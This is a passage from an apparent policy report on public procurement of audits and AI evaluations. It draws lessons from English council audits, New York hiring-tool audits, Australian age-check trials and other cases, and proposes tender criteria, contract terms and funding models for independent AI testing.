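England has the clearest recent example of a public buyer that went from weighting price and quality equally to weighting quality much more heavily. Until 2015 the Audit Commission, a public body, appointed the auditors of English councils. Since then nearly all councils, police bodies and fire authorities have used Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company set up by the councils' national association, which chooses private firms and sets standard fees. Councils therefore can't easily replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, but the firms can still underbid each other.

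PSAA gave price and quality equal weight in its 2017 purchase, and standard fees fell by 23%. In the first year of the new contracts, about 40% of audits missed the deadline, up from 13% the year before. The Redmond Review (2020), an independent inquiry commissioned by the government, judged that fees were at least 25% below what auditors needed to meet the requirements properly.

The delays then became far worse, and only five of 467 bodies had an audit opinion on their 2022/23 accounts by the September 2023 deadline. The government eventually set cut-off dates, the first of which, in December 2024, covered all overdue years up to 2022/23. Auditors who couldn't finish in time had to issue a disclaimer, a statement that they had too little evidence to give an opinion, and hundreds of audits ended that way.

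For the 2022 purchase, PSAA raised the weight on quality to 80% and cut the weight on price to 20%. It warned councils to expect total fees to rise by about 150%, starting with the 2023/24 audits.

It is tempting to read this as proof that cheap audits fail, but several other things changed at the same time:

- After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, pressed firms to do more work. In local government much of it went into checking the values of property and pensions.
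- Few accountants specialise in council audits, and firms could not quickly replace those who left.
- The pandemic disrupted audits, and some councils produced their own accounts late or in poor condition.

The low fees of 2017 probably did not cause the crisis by themselves. Fees had also fallen by about 40% in 2012, when the Audit Commission outsourced its remaining audit work, and most audits were still on time for several years afterwards. But the 2017 fees left firms with little money to hire staff when the work grew, and the contracts lasted five years. Firms with too few council auditors also had good reason to put them on better-paid work.

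The new weights alone do not explain the later rise in fees. By 2022 firms knew how much work the regulator expected, and PSAA badly needed them to bid. Even a tender that gave half the marks to price would probably have produced much higher fees.

Lateness is also a poor measure of how thorough auditors are. A firm can finish on time by doing too little, and tighter regulation may have led English auditors to finish late rather than skip necessary work. *Liberalising audit markets for local government* (De Widt et al., 2021), which compares England with the Netherlands, notes that few studies have traced how audit markets evolve. That makes it harder to say what would have happened in England with a different tender.

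Higher fees have not brought a quick recovery. When an auditor disclaims one year's accounts, the next auditor has no reliable opening figures, and rebuilding them takes several years. In 2026 councils were still working to cut-off dates of 27 February 2026 for the 2024/25 accounts and 31 January 2027 for the 2025/26 accounts. A bill the government introduced in July 2025 provides for a new Local Audit Office to oversee the system and take over appointing auditors.

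### Italian public works

*Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2014) comes closer to isolating the effect of the award rule. Many Italian authorities used to award public works through average-bid auctions, which reject the most extreme bids and favour a bid near the average of the rest. Some then switched to first-price auctions, in which the lowest bid wins. Decarolis compared contracts under the two rules and found that first-price auctions lowered the winning price but worsened performance, measured by delays and cost overruns.

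A bidder that offers a very low price may be efficient, or may be counting on renegotiating later. An average-bid auction makes it harder for the second kind of bidder to win, but it also doesn't reward efficient firms for their lower prices, and groups of firms can coordinate their bids to shift the average. So part of the price drop may have come from ending a bad rule. The authorities that switched early may also have differed from the rest. Finally, a bridge finished on time and on budget can still be badly built.

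For AI evaluations, overruns would be less worrying than thin testing, because the buyer at least sees the bill.

At the Italian utility described in the previous section, suppliers' work improved without a rise in prices after the company began rating them. Price still mattered in its auctions, but firms now had something to lose by doing poor work. Other changes at the company at the same time may have contributed to the improvement, and suppliers might have neglected anything the inspectors did not check.

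### Competition for customers who want to pass

Competition can have a very different effect when the auditee chooses and pays the tester. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Car owners could choose their garage, and most wanted to pass. The state capped the price of a test, so garages had less room to compete on price.

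Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Bennett and colleagues took higher pass rates for comparable cars as a sign of leniency. With so many tests, this measure is reasonable but indirect, because owners in areas with many garages may look after their cars better in ways the records don't show. Better care is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because the risk of losing customers gives garages a reason to be lenient.

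It is less clear whether the same thing happens in company audits. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* describes conflicting evidence. Having few competitors can make auditors complacent, but it also makes it harder for a company to replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

### What plausibly applies to AI evaluation

The American audit studies and the Florida reform suggest that competition is compatible with good work when the buyer also considers bidders' ability to do the job. They provide less evidence about awards based on price alone, because GAO's "technical evaluation" group includes only buyers who considered enough technical factors, and its comparison group includes some who considered a few. The Italian works contracts and the English audits show the problems that can arise when winning bids are too low to cover the work, although the English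 audits also came to require more work.

A public buyer can probably choose on price more safely if it screens firms first and checks their work afterwards. GAO describes a large buyer of audits for New York City that listed only firms that had passed an independent review, chose among them on cost and hours of work, and checked the finished audits before letting a firm bid again. GAO gave no failure rate for those audits, so the example shows only that the method can work. AISI could do something similar because it has its own testers, but a hospital buying a single evaluation of a diagnostic tool would find it much harder.

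The failure rates themselves should not be applied to AI evaluation, which still lacks detailed standards for inspectors to use. The inspections also measured whether auditors followed the standards, not how likely they were to find a serious problem. An AI evaluator could document every step of a test that was unlikely to reveal the hazard.

England's experience shows the risk of long fixed-price contracts. Auditors' work grew while their fees stayed low, and the same is likely in AI evaluation, where newer models need larger testing budgets. A regulator inspected the English firms' files, which made it risky to cut corners, so much of the strain led to late audits. An AI evaluator without such a regulator would find it easier to deliver a superficial report on time.

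The emissions study applies mainly to audits that the audited company pays for, such as New York City's bias audits and the outside evaluations that developers commission under the EU's Code of Practice. If governments encourage more audit firms to enter those markets, prices may fall, but developers will also find it easier to shop for a lenient evaluator.

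## Audits of AI systems in use: what was paid for and what was learned

New York City employers must buy yearly bias audits of their hiring software, which puts them in much the same position as car owners who want to pass an emissions test. Elsewhere governments, and in one case an EU research grant, have paid for tests of AI systems that affect the public. These cases give some idea of whether the way an audit was bought limited what it could find.

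### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring tools. The auditor works out how often a tool selects applicants of each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit, but employers must publish a summary of the results, which an applicant could use against them in court.

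Few employers published audit reports or the required notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour per employer. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, and 23 of the 26 that replied to a follow-up survey said the law didn't apply to them.

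Some employers bought an audit but did not publish it. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people working under the law. According to Wright and colleagues, several of the auditors interviewed had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. A client may prefer to risk a city fine of at most $1,500 a day per violation rather than give evidence to someone who might sue for discrimination.

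Auditors also had trouble getting data. Employers usually rent their hiring software, so the vendor holds much of the data, but the law places no duties on vendors. Some auditors ran into non-disclosure agreements, and one had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that, with so little guidance, anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick data that gave "stellar results".

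The interviews contain little information about fees. Two people who help companies prepare for audits said this work paid better than the audit itself, which a client needs only once a year. Some auditors sell both services, which gives them a reason to keep the client happy.

Wright and colleagues found that only nine (2.3%) of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, and 53% of those contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The first figure is a share of ratios and the second a share of audits, so the findings are closer than they look. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 in each. If 2.3% of ratios fall below 0.8, independently of each other, a report with 30 ratios has about a 50% chance of containing at least one. Neither count includes the audits that employers withheld, and auditors said in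 the interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8.

Missing data makes even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown. With *x* such applicants, a group's true selection rate could lie anywhere from

selected / (applied + *x*) to (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio would drop to 0.67. If the tool advanced them, the ratio would rise to 1. By this method, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants are spread across the groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

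Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The city lets auditors use "test data" if there are too few real records, and one audit relied on scores from a random number generator. Employers that use the same tool may also pool their records, so an employer can post an audit that covers almost none of its own decisions. Paying more would not have fixed most of these problems, because the rules allow them and vendors control much of the data.

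The city's own checks were weak too. New York's State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the audits that 32 companies had posted, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

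The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department's reviewers were public employees who had no client to please and did not have to bid low for the work, so superficial checking can happen without price competition.

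### Australia's test of age checks

In 2024 the Australian government sought a contractor to test whether technology could keep children off pornography sites and under-16s off social media. Its communications department gave bidders four weeks, from 10 September to 8 October, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Age Assurance Technology Trial 2024* (2024). Brandon How, in *Age verification trial tests to be outsourced*, reported a budget of A$6.5 million for the whole trial, including the tester's contract.

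The Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a British body, led the winning consortium. In *Tender awarded for Australian Government’s age assurance trial*, Australia's Department of Infrastructure describes ACCS as independent and accredited to assess age-checking products. ACCS asked each vendor for a "practice statement" about its product, interviewed the vendor about it, and then ran tests. Schools and mystery shoppers took part. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. ACCS says in a letter released by the department that the trial finished within eight months.

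The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) concludes that age checks can work in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively". It found no substantial technical obstacles and judged vendors' data handling to be "robust, appropriate and secure", but added that no single solution suits every setting. The scheme's preliminary findings, however, had reported that some vendors were preparing to keep more personal data than they needed, in case regulators later asked for it.

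John Pane, the only digital rights representative on the trial's 20-person advisory board, resigned in August 2025. He called the final report a "sales pitch", according to Information Age's *Big red F age assurance advisor hits out at final report*. His organisation, Electronic Frontiers Australia, later said that internal assessments by the privacy regulator supported its doubts about vendors' compliance with privacy law. The trade publication Biometric Update was unimpressed by that claim in its article *In Australia, platforms skirt age laws*.

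A group representing large technology companies had also complained, halfway through the trial, about conflicts of interest. But according to Biometric Update's *Group repping Big Tech lodged complaint about Australia’s age assurance trial*, the trial's website disclosed them. Disclosure helps readers judge a conflict but doesn't remove it. ACCS earns its income from certifying age-checking products, so the vendors it tested were also possible customers.

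Other critics objected during the trial that ACCS had so far tried only one type of technology on children, and that the tight timetable put quality at risk. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial on track amid sweeping online regulatory changes in Australia* reports that ACCS said it had always planned to interview vendors first and test afterwards. That is a fair reply to the first objection, but it doesn't address the risk from the tight timetable.

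Parliament passed the under-16 limit in November 2024, about nine months before the trial's final report, so a negative result would have been less useful to the government than the trial's purpose suggests. The results could still affect how platforms carried out the checks, and the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* describes them as part of the evidence for the online safety regulator's guidance. The limit took effect in December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that fail to take reasonable steps.

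### Facial recognition tests for British police

British police and the Home Office have commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the state-owned institute that DSIT later chose to run its Centre for AI Measurement. In 2023 NPL reported on software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use to scan crowds for people on a watchlist. The software gives each possible match a score, and the police choose the threshold score at which it raises an alert. At a threshold of 0.6, NPL found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black people more often than others.

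The Metropolitan Police cited the results as support for using the software at a setting of 0.6 or above. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who had evaluated the force's earlier trials, objected that NPL had seen too few false matches at that setting to support a claim that the software was unbiased. The objection is sound in principle, because a test with few false matches can miss a real bias, just as a small uplift study can miss a real effect.

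NPL later got a much clearer result when it tested a different system, which compares images of suspects with photographs on the Police National Database. At one setting, the system produced false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. For Black women the rate was 9.9%.

The Home Office published these figures in December 2025 and said it had bought a replacement algorithm. The Guardian reported that police leaders had learned of the bias more than a year earlier and raised the threshold, then reversed the change after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The buyers were themselves being audited and still received an unwelcome finding, but they were slow to act on it.

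### Audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act restricts whom a very large platform can hire for its yearly audit. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. Platforms must also give the auditor access to their data and premises and answer its questions. Software vendors in New York have no such duties to the auditor.

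The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) describes the audits as a check that platforms apply their content moderation policies. The audits also cover other duties, such as assessing the risks of recommendation algorithms. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't.

These rules remove some motives for leniency, such as the hope of selling advice to the platform soon after the audit. But the platform still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The rules also don't prevent auditors from putting in little effort, and the published opinions wouldn't reveal it if they did.

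### Barcelona's employment service

An outside audit in Barcelona had access to far more data than most of the New York audits. Barcelona Activa, a city agency, uses software called TalentClue to find candidates for employers' vacancies. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The audit was part of an EU-funded research project, so the auditor didn't depend on the agency for its fee.

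The service's shortlists showed large gaps when broken down by type of job and by origin. Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Group | Share shortlisted | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | Men, 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Women, jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | Men, 9.45% | 0.79 |
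| Women, full-time jobs | 9.00% | Men, 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates from other EU countries | 5.80% | Spanish candidates, 10.27% | 0.56 |

The data also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records before the audit.

Galdón-Clavell argues that audits limited to overall hiring rates, like those under New York's law, would have cleared the system. That may be overstated, since New York's auditors examine how often a tool advances candidates and might have noticed a gap in shortlisting. But the law would not have required them to break the results down by salary, working hours or age.

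The funding terms limited the audit to bias, so it didn't measure the system's reliability or privacy protection. TalentClue's supplier withheld the matching and ranking rules from the agency and the auditor. There was also no data on candidates' qualifications. Galdón-Clavell therefore can't say how far the gaps came from the software, the agency's staff or differences between the candidates.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor who looked at only one year could have reported either a serious problem or a minor one, depending on the year.

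### What suppliers report about themselves

Many American local governments buy AI without commissioning a test first and rely partly on what the supplier tells them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public bodies, created a "FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions for suppliers, and more than 300 public organisations have used it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from the public sector.

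Twenty-one of the 39 FactSheets gave no performance results. Most of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Some other FactSheets gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not easily repeat them or compare products. Suppliers were better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 FactSheets got full marks for this.

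Suppliers had reasons to be vague. They feared competitors would use public records laws to read their answers, and some saw the FactSheet mainly as advertising. Many also build on models from larger companies and don't know what data those companies used for training. An outside tester could have measured how often a city's chatbot answered residents correctly, but not recovered training records the supplier had never seen.

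The gaps in Barcelona appeared in records of how the agency used the software, and staff chose the search terms and the final shortlists. Even a complete and honest FactSheet, or an outside test of the software alone, might therefore not have revealed them.

### What buyers and auditors say about the market

The public staff whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed wanted to know different things about AI. One had no interest in how it worked and asked only "how does it solve the problem?" Another was always thinking about training data and the risk to women and people of colour. Both groups of interviewees acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. Johnson and colleagues had found the same difficulty in earlier interviews with US city staff. Some agencies rely instead on general security certificates, which don't show whether a model is accurate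 or biased.

A buyer in that position would also struggle to specify an outside test or judge the resulting report. In a study that Kuehnert and colleagues cite, Brauneis and Goodman sent records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic information about their own algorithms, including what training data the developers had used.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a 2024 government study that counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, 84 of them specialists. The industry employed more than 12,500 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy. These figures don't measure how well the firms test. The paper also cites an international survey in which only 37% of people who identified themselves as algorithmic auditing practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. DSIT's 2025 plan for the assurance market lists uncertain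 quality, scarce skills and poor access to information among the obstacles.

### How far the purchase limited the findings

| Audit | Who paid | Who chose the auditor | Main limits on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring tools | Employer | Employer | Narrow legal test; data held by vendors; unpublished reports |
| Australian age checks | Government | Government, by tender | Volunteer vendors; short timetable; partial reliance on vendors' own accounts |
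| British facial recognition | Police and Home Office | Police and Home Office | Few false matches in the 2023 test |
| EU platforms | Platform | Platform | Auditor may want to keep the client |
| Barcelona employment service | EU research grant | Research project | Funding for bias only; matching rules withheld |

How the audits were bought clearly limited their findings in New York and Barcelona, where the buyer's legal duty or the funder's terms fixed the questions in advance. A similar effect is plausible in Australia but harder to prove, because a longer trial by a tester with no ties to the industry might have reached the same conclusions. In Britain, the 2023 test needed more data at the setting the police wanted to use. A larger budget might have paid for that data, but there is no comparable, better-funded test to confirm this.

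None of these cases shows how choosing the lowest bidder affects an audit. The Australian tester won a competition, but the tender notice doesn't state how much price counted, and New York's employers don't publish what they pay. The Barcelona audit found more than New York's audits typically do, apparently because it had access to five years of detailed records.

These five cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a random sample. They are known because a law required publication, a government released a report, or the auditor wrote about the work, so audits that embarrassed the buyer are more likely to be missing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard of Eticas, which carries out such audits, describe one of a Latin American government's system that predicted risks to children and scored 3.9 million of them. The audit found that the system worked in practice as a poverty detector.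 Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, and it was never released. The findings became public six years later only because the auditors described them without naming the country.

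## Contract terms and quality criteria that improve the evidence

In New York and Barcelona, the purchase terms limited the audits before testing began. A public buyer that writes its own contract can avoid some of those limits. It first has to decide for which parts of the work it can safely choose a supplier by price.

### Which tasks suit the lowest price

A task suits a lowest-price award if checking whether the work was done carefully costs the buyer a small fraction of the cost of the work itself. The table sorts common evaluation tasks by this criterion.

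| Task | What the buyer can check | What it can't easily check | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting an open-weight model | Uptime; answers to known prompts | Very little | Lowest price |
| Running a fixed benchmark | A sample of results, by rerunning it | Very little | Lowest price |
| Calibrating an automated grader | Agreement with a hidden set of expert marks | Marks for new kinds of answer | Price, among firms that pass a threshold |
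| Building a new test | Accuracy of the questions; scores on several models | Hazards the questions leave out | Mostly quality |
| Red-teaming | Any attack that worked | Whether a clean result means a safe model or a weak search | Quality |
| Human uplift trial | Numbers, randomisation, raw data | Recruitment and supervision | Quality |
| Threat modelling | Sources and reasoning | Threats that nobody thought of | Quality |

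NIST's programme for testing models on blind datasets, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, belongs near the top of the table because whoever holds the data can repeat a run. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods, and supplementing expertise. A buyer can often choose an assessor on price if it needs claims confirmed, but it will struggle to judge the work if it needs expertise it lacks.

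Some tasks are harder to sort into those that can be awarded on price and those that can't. If the evaluator chooses the prompts, tools and token budget for a "fixed" benchmark, it can cut its costs by giving the model less chance to succeed. The contract has to set all three before the buyer can safely award the work on price. In a bias audit, anyone can repeat the arithmetic in minutes, but New York's auditors could choose data that had little to do with the employer. A buyer could award the arithmetic on price if it supplied the data itself. This sorting also assumes that the buyer has its own testers, since a buyer without them may find even a simple test hard to check.

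One recent proposal comes fairly close to a lowest-price award. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. It proposes screening bids for technical adequacy, security, expertise and staffing, then comparing the costs of those that pass. But it also proposes counting the results of past quality reviews, and assigning work by rotation or by a competition not based on price alone. Without those additions, a firm that barely passed the screening would beat a much better one that charged more.

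### Criteria that a tender can score

Experts often disagree about AI safety proposals, so a buyer should score bidders on criteria it can verify rather than give a general mark for "quality of approach". The most informative criterion is probably performance on a short, paid trial task. The buyer trains ten hidden faults into a copy of an open-weight model and gives each shortlisted firm two weeks to find them. If the faults are equally hard to find and each detection is independent of the others, a firm with an 80% chance of finding each fault will find at least six of them 97% of the time, while a firm with a 30% chance will do so only 5% of the time.

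The trial is much worse at ranking good firms. A firm with a 70% chance of detecting each fault would match or beat a firm with an 80% chance in about 40% of trials. A pass mark of six faults is therefore more useful than a ranking, and each fault found beyond six should earn only a few points. The buyer should also deduct points for false alarms, because otherwise a firm could pass by flagging everything.

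Firms will also work harder when they know they are being tested. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, where test cases can be disguised as routine work. After awarding the contract, a buyer of AI evaluations could do this by sending the evaluator a deliberately altered model as if it were an ordinary job.

The other criteria concern the plan and the people:

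- **Named experts.** The buyer scores only the people who will do the work and the days each will spend on it. The firm needs consent to replace them.
- **Elicitation plan.** Bidders state the token budget, number of attempts, tools and any further training, and explain which attacker this effort is meant to match.
- **Statistical power.** Bidders state the upper bound on the failure rate that a clean result would support, after allowing for repeated prompts, and not just how many trials they will run.
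- **Threat coverage.** Bidders match each threat to a test and list the threats they would leave untested.
- **Conflicts of interest.** This should be pass or fail, so that a strong plan can't make up for a conflict. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who holds shares in the company under evaluation, or whose close family does, and would stop evaluators from selling it advice. Brundage and colleagues add cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction.
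- **Past accuracy.** Results of earlier back-checks count, and a newcomer gets a neutral mark instead of zero.

Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same circles and think about AI risk in similar ways. Rules on shareholdings don't address these shared opinions. A buyer could give credit for team members from other fields, such as hospital safety or fraud investigation, although it would be hard to show that they find more hazards.

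### What the report must contain

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of facts to publish with every evaluation: who the auditors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also recommends that auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

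Staufer and colleagues scored each part of 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 as 0, 1 or 2. The reports did best on what the evaluators tested (1.25 on average) and how they tested it (1.15). They averaged 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on how auditors were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 gave no information on how auditors were chosen and paid, including all seven from AISI, METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests frontier models.

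A public buyer can supply much of the missing information itself, since it knows how it chose the evaluator, what it paid and what access it arranged. It can require the evaluator to supply the rest before the final payment. However, the scores measure only how fully a report describes the work, so an evaluator could complete every part of the card after a poor test.

The card should also list the changes to the model that would make the result obsolete. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing and separate the results of planned tests from those of later exploration. They also propose accepting "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. The buyer should pay in full for such a finding, or evaluators will be tempted to reach a firmer conclusion than they can support.

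Buyers can draw some of their testing standards from existing guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together public institutes from ten members, has completed guidance for third-party evaluators. UK AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare.

### Nine contract terms

| Term | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
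|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, with competition on quality | Bidders cut the test to cut the price | Economic theory; no direct trial | No savings from price competition |
| Guaranteed access | The evaluator can't see what it needs | Good: several audits lacked key data | Security and legal work |
| Minimum effort | Rushed or skipped work | Mixed: more hours went with better school audits, but proof of service did little in the laboratory | Padding |
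| Paid back-checks | Missing or false results | Strongest, from Gujarat, but tested only as part of a package | Roughly a tenth of the budget |
| Publication rights | Buried findings | Individual cases | Redaction and delay |
| Retesting after updates | Out-of-date results | Good evidence that results expire; little on what retests find | A reserve fund |
| Parallel suppliers | Blind spots of a single firm | Statistical reasoning | A second fee |
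| Bounties | No reward for continuing to search | Practice in software security | Prizes, and staff to confirm claims |
| Liability | No penalty for careless work | A laboratory experiment and US audit contracts | Insurance; fewer bidders |

Before fixing a budget, the buyer can publish a draft specification and ask several firms how much testing they could do for the proposed amount. This partly answers the main objection to a fixed budget, which is that the buyer may set it wrongly.

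A contract can't create access that the law or the developer withholds, and even public auditors can be blocked. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for data and failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely records. The contract should therefore count deadlines from the date access begins and name someone to settle disputes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* adds that free computing credits give an evaluator only partial control because the provider can withdraw them, so it is safer for the buyer to pay for the computing.

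Setting a minimum number of days penalises firms with good automated tools. A buyer could let a firm offer fewer days if it did well in the trial task, and set minimums for attempts and tokens instead.

Repeating a shallow test gives the same clean result, so part of the money for back-checks should pay for looking for problems in a different way. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for replication that neither the original evaluator nor the companies funding it could veto.

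Publishing a report can expose trade secrets or help attackers. Kalkar and colleagues propose several versions of each report: a full one for the company and the oversight body, a narrower one for organisations that use the system, and a public statement of the scope, result and limitations. The developer could correct errors and request redactions, but could not block the public statement. An evaluator that has read the full text can also tell readers whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR has done for one company's safety document.

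The buyer can run a cheap automated check after each update and pay for a fuller retest if the scores change by more than an agreed amount. The buyer also doesn't have to rely on the developer to report updates. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early tool that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its public interface.

A second supplier is useful even if it finds many of the same problems, because the overlap helps estimate how many hazards both firms missed. Suppose the main evaluator finds eight hazards and the second finds five, four of which are also on the main evaluator's list. The main evaluator found four of the second firm's five, so its detection probability is roughly 80%. Dividing eight by 80% gives about ten hazards in all. The two firms found nine between them, so about one is still missing. With numbers this small, the true detection probability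 could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The 80% estimate will also be too high if both firms miss the same kinds of hazard.

Kalkar and colleagues oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures, presumably because it would give them a stake in the result. Offering bounties for failures only to researchers without a contract avoids this, because the evaluator's fee stays the same however many failures it finds. The bounties also give those researchers a reason to look for failures the evaluator missed.

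A contract could hold evaluators liable for breaches that the buyer can prove, such as invented results, skipped tests or a hidden conflict of interest. Liability for every missed hazard would be unfair, since even a careful evaluator misses some, and few small firms could insure against it. By contrast, a US federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed verification bodies from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so they could not be sued for carelessness.

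Evaluators need protection from the companies they test, and Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports calls for legal safe harbours to provide it. Brundage and colleagues would grant safe harbours only to evaluators who follow good practice.

### Who should pay

These terms assume that a public body pays. When the law requires a company to undergo an audit, the money could come from several sources.

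| Payer | Closest existing model | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Most AI audits today | Needs no new institution | The company can shop for a lenient auditor |
| Regulator's fund | Fees that drug companies pay for US safety reviews | The regulator controls the work | The regulator may buy cheaply |
| Industry levy run by an independent body | Fees that fund the US overseer of company auditors | Separates payment from choice | Needs a law, or companies can stop paying |
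| Insurer | Few precedents in AI | Loses money if it misjudges a risk | Cares mainly about losses it covers |

Brundage and colleagues think having insurers or regulators pay for audits deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Their caution seems right. An insurer that covers losses only up to €50 million has little financial reason to look for a disaster that would cost €1 billion, and it may exclude AI risks from its policies altogether.

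Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay into a compulsory fund whose administrator would select and pay the evaluators. The precedents they cite are only partial matches. The levy on American public companies pays for the body that oversees auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies' fees pay for reviews by the regulator's staff. Gujarat's central fund is a closer match, but it was tested together with several other changes.

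The proposed administrator would pay evaluators when they reached agreed milestones, without seeing their findings. This would protect the administrator's impartiality but leave it unable to tell good work from bad, so a separate oversight body would have to inspect the evaluations.

A levy need not cost the companies much more than paying auditors directly. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, the fund would need $10 million plus its running costs. However, the companies would lose control over the choice of auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary version, with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members providing the initial funding. A voluntary fund could start sooner, but it would depend on the continued goodwill of the companies being assessed.

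Kalkar and colleagues report that, from 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual audits by auditors who are financially independent of them. California has created an official status for verification bodies but doesn't require anyone to use them.

### The right to test a product after buying it

An agency that buys an AI product can write the right to test it into the contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the US government's central purchasing, did this in a clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use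 at any time. The contractor must report any material change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards or performance within seven days, and the agency can use that report to decide when to retest.

Other parts of the clause should help evaluators. When a system searches for information or acts in several stages, contractors must provide a summary of the recorded steps, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains. The clause also overrides contractors' commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), so a vendor's standard terms should not be able to block the tests.

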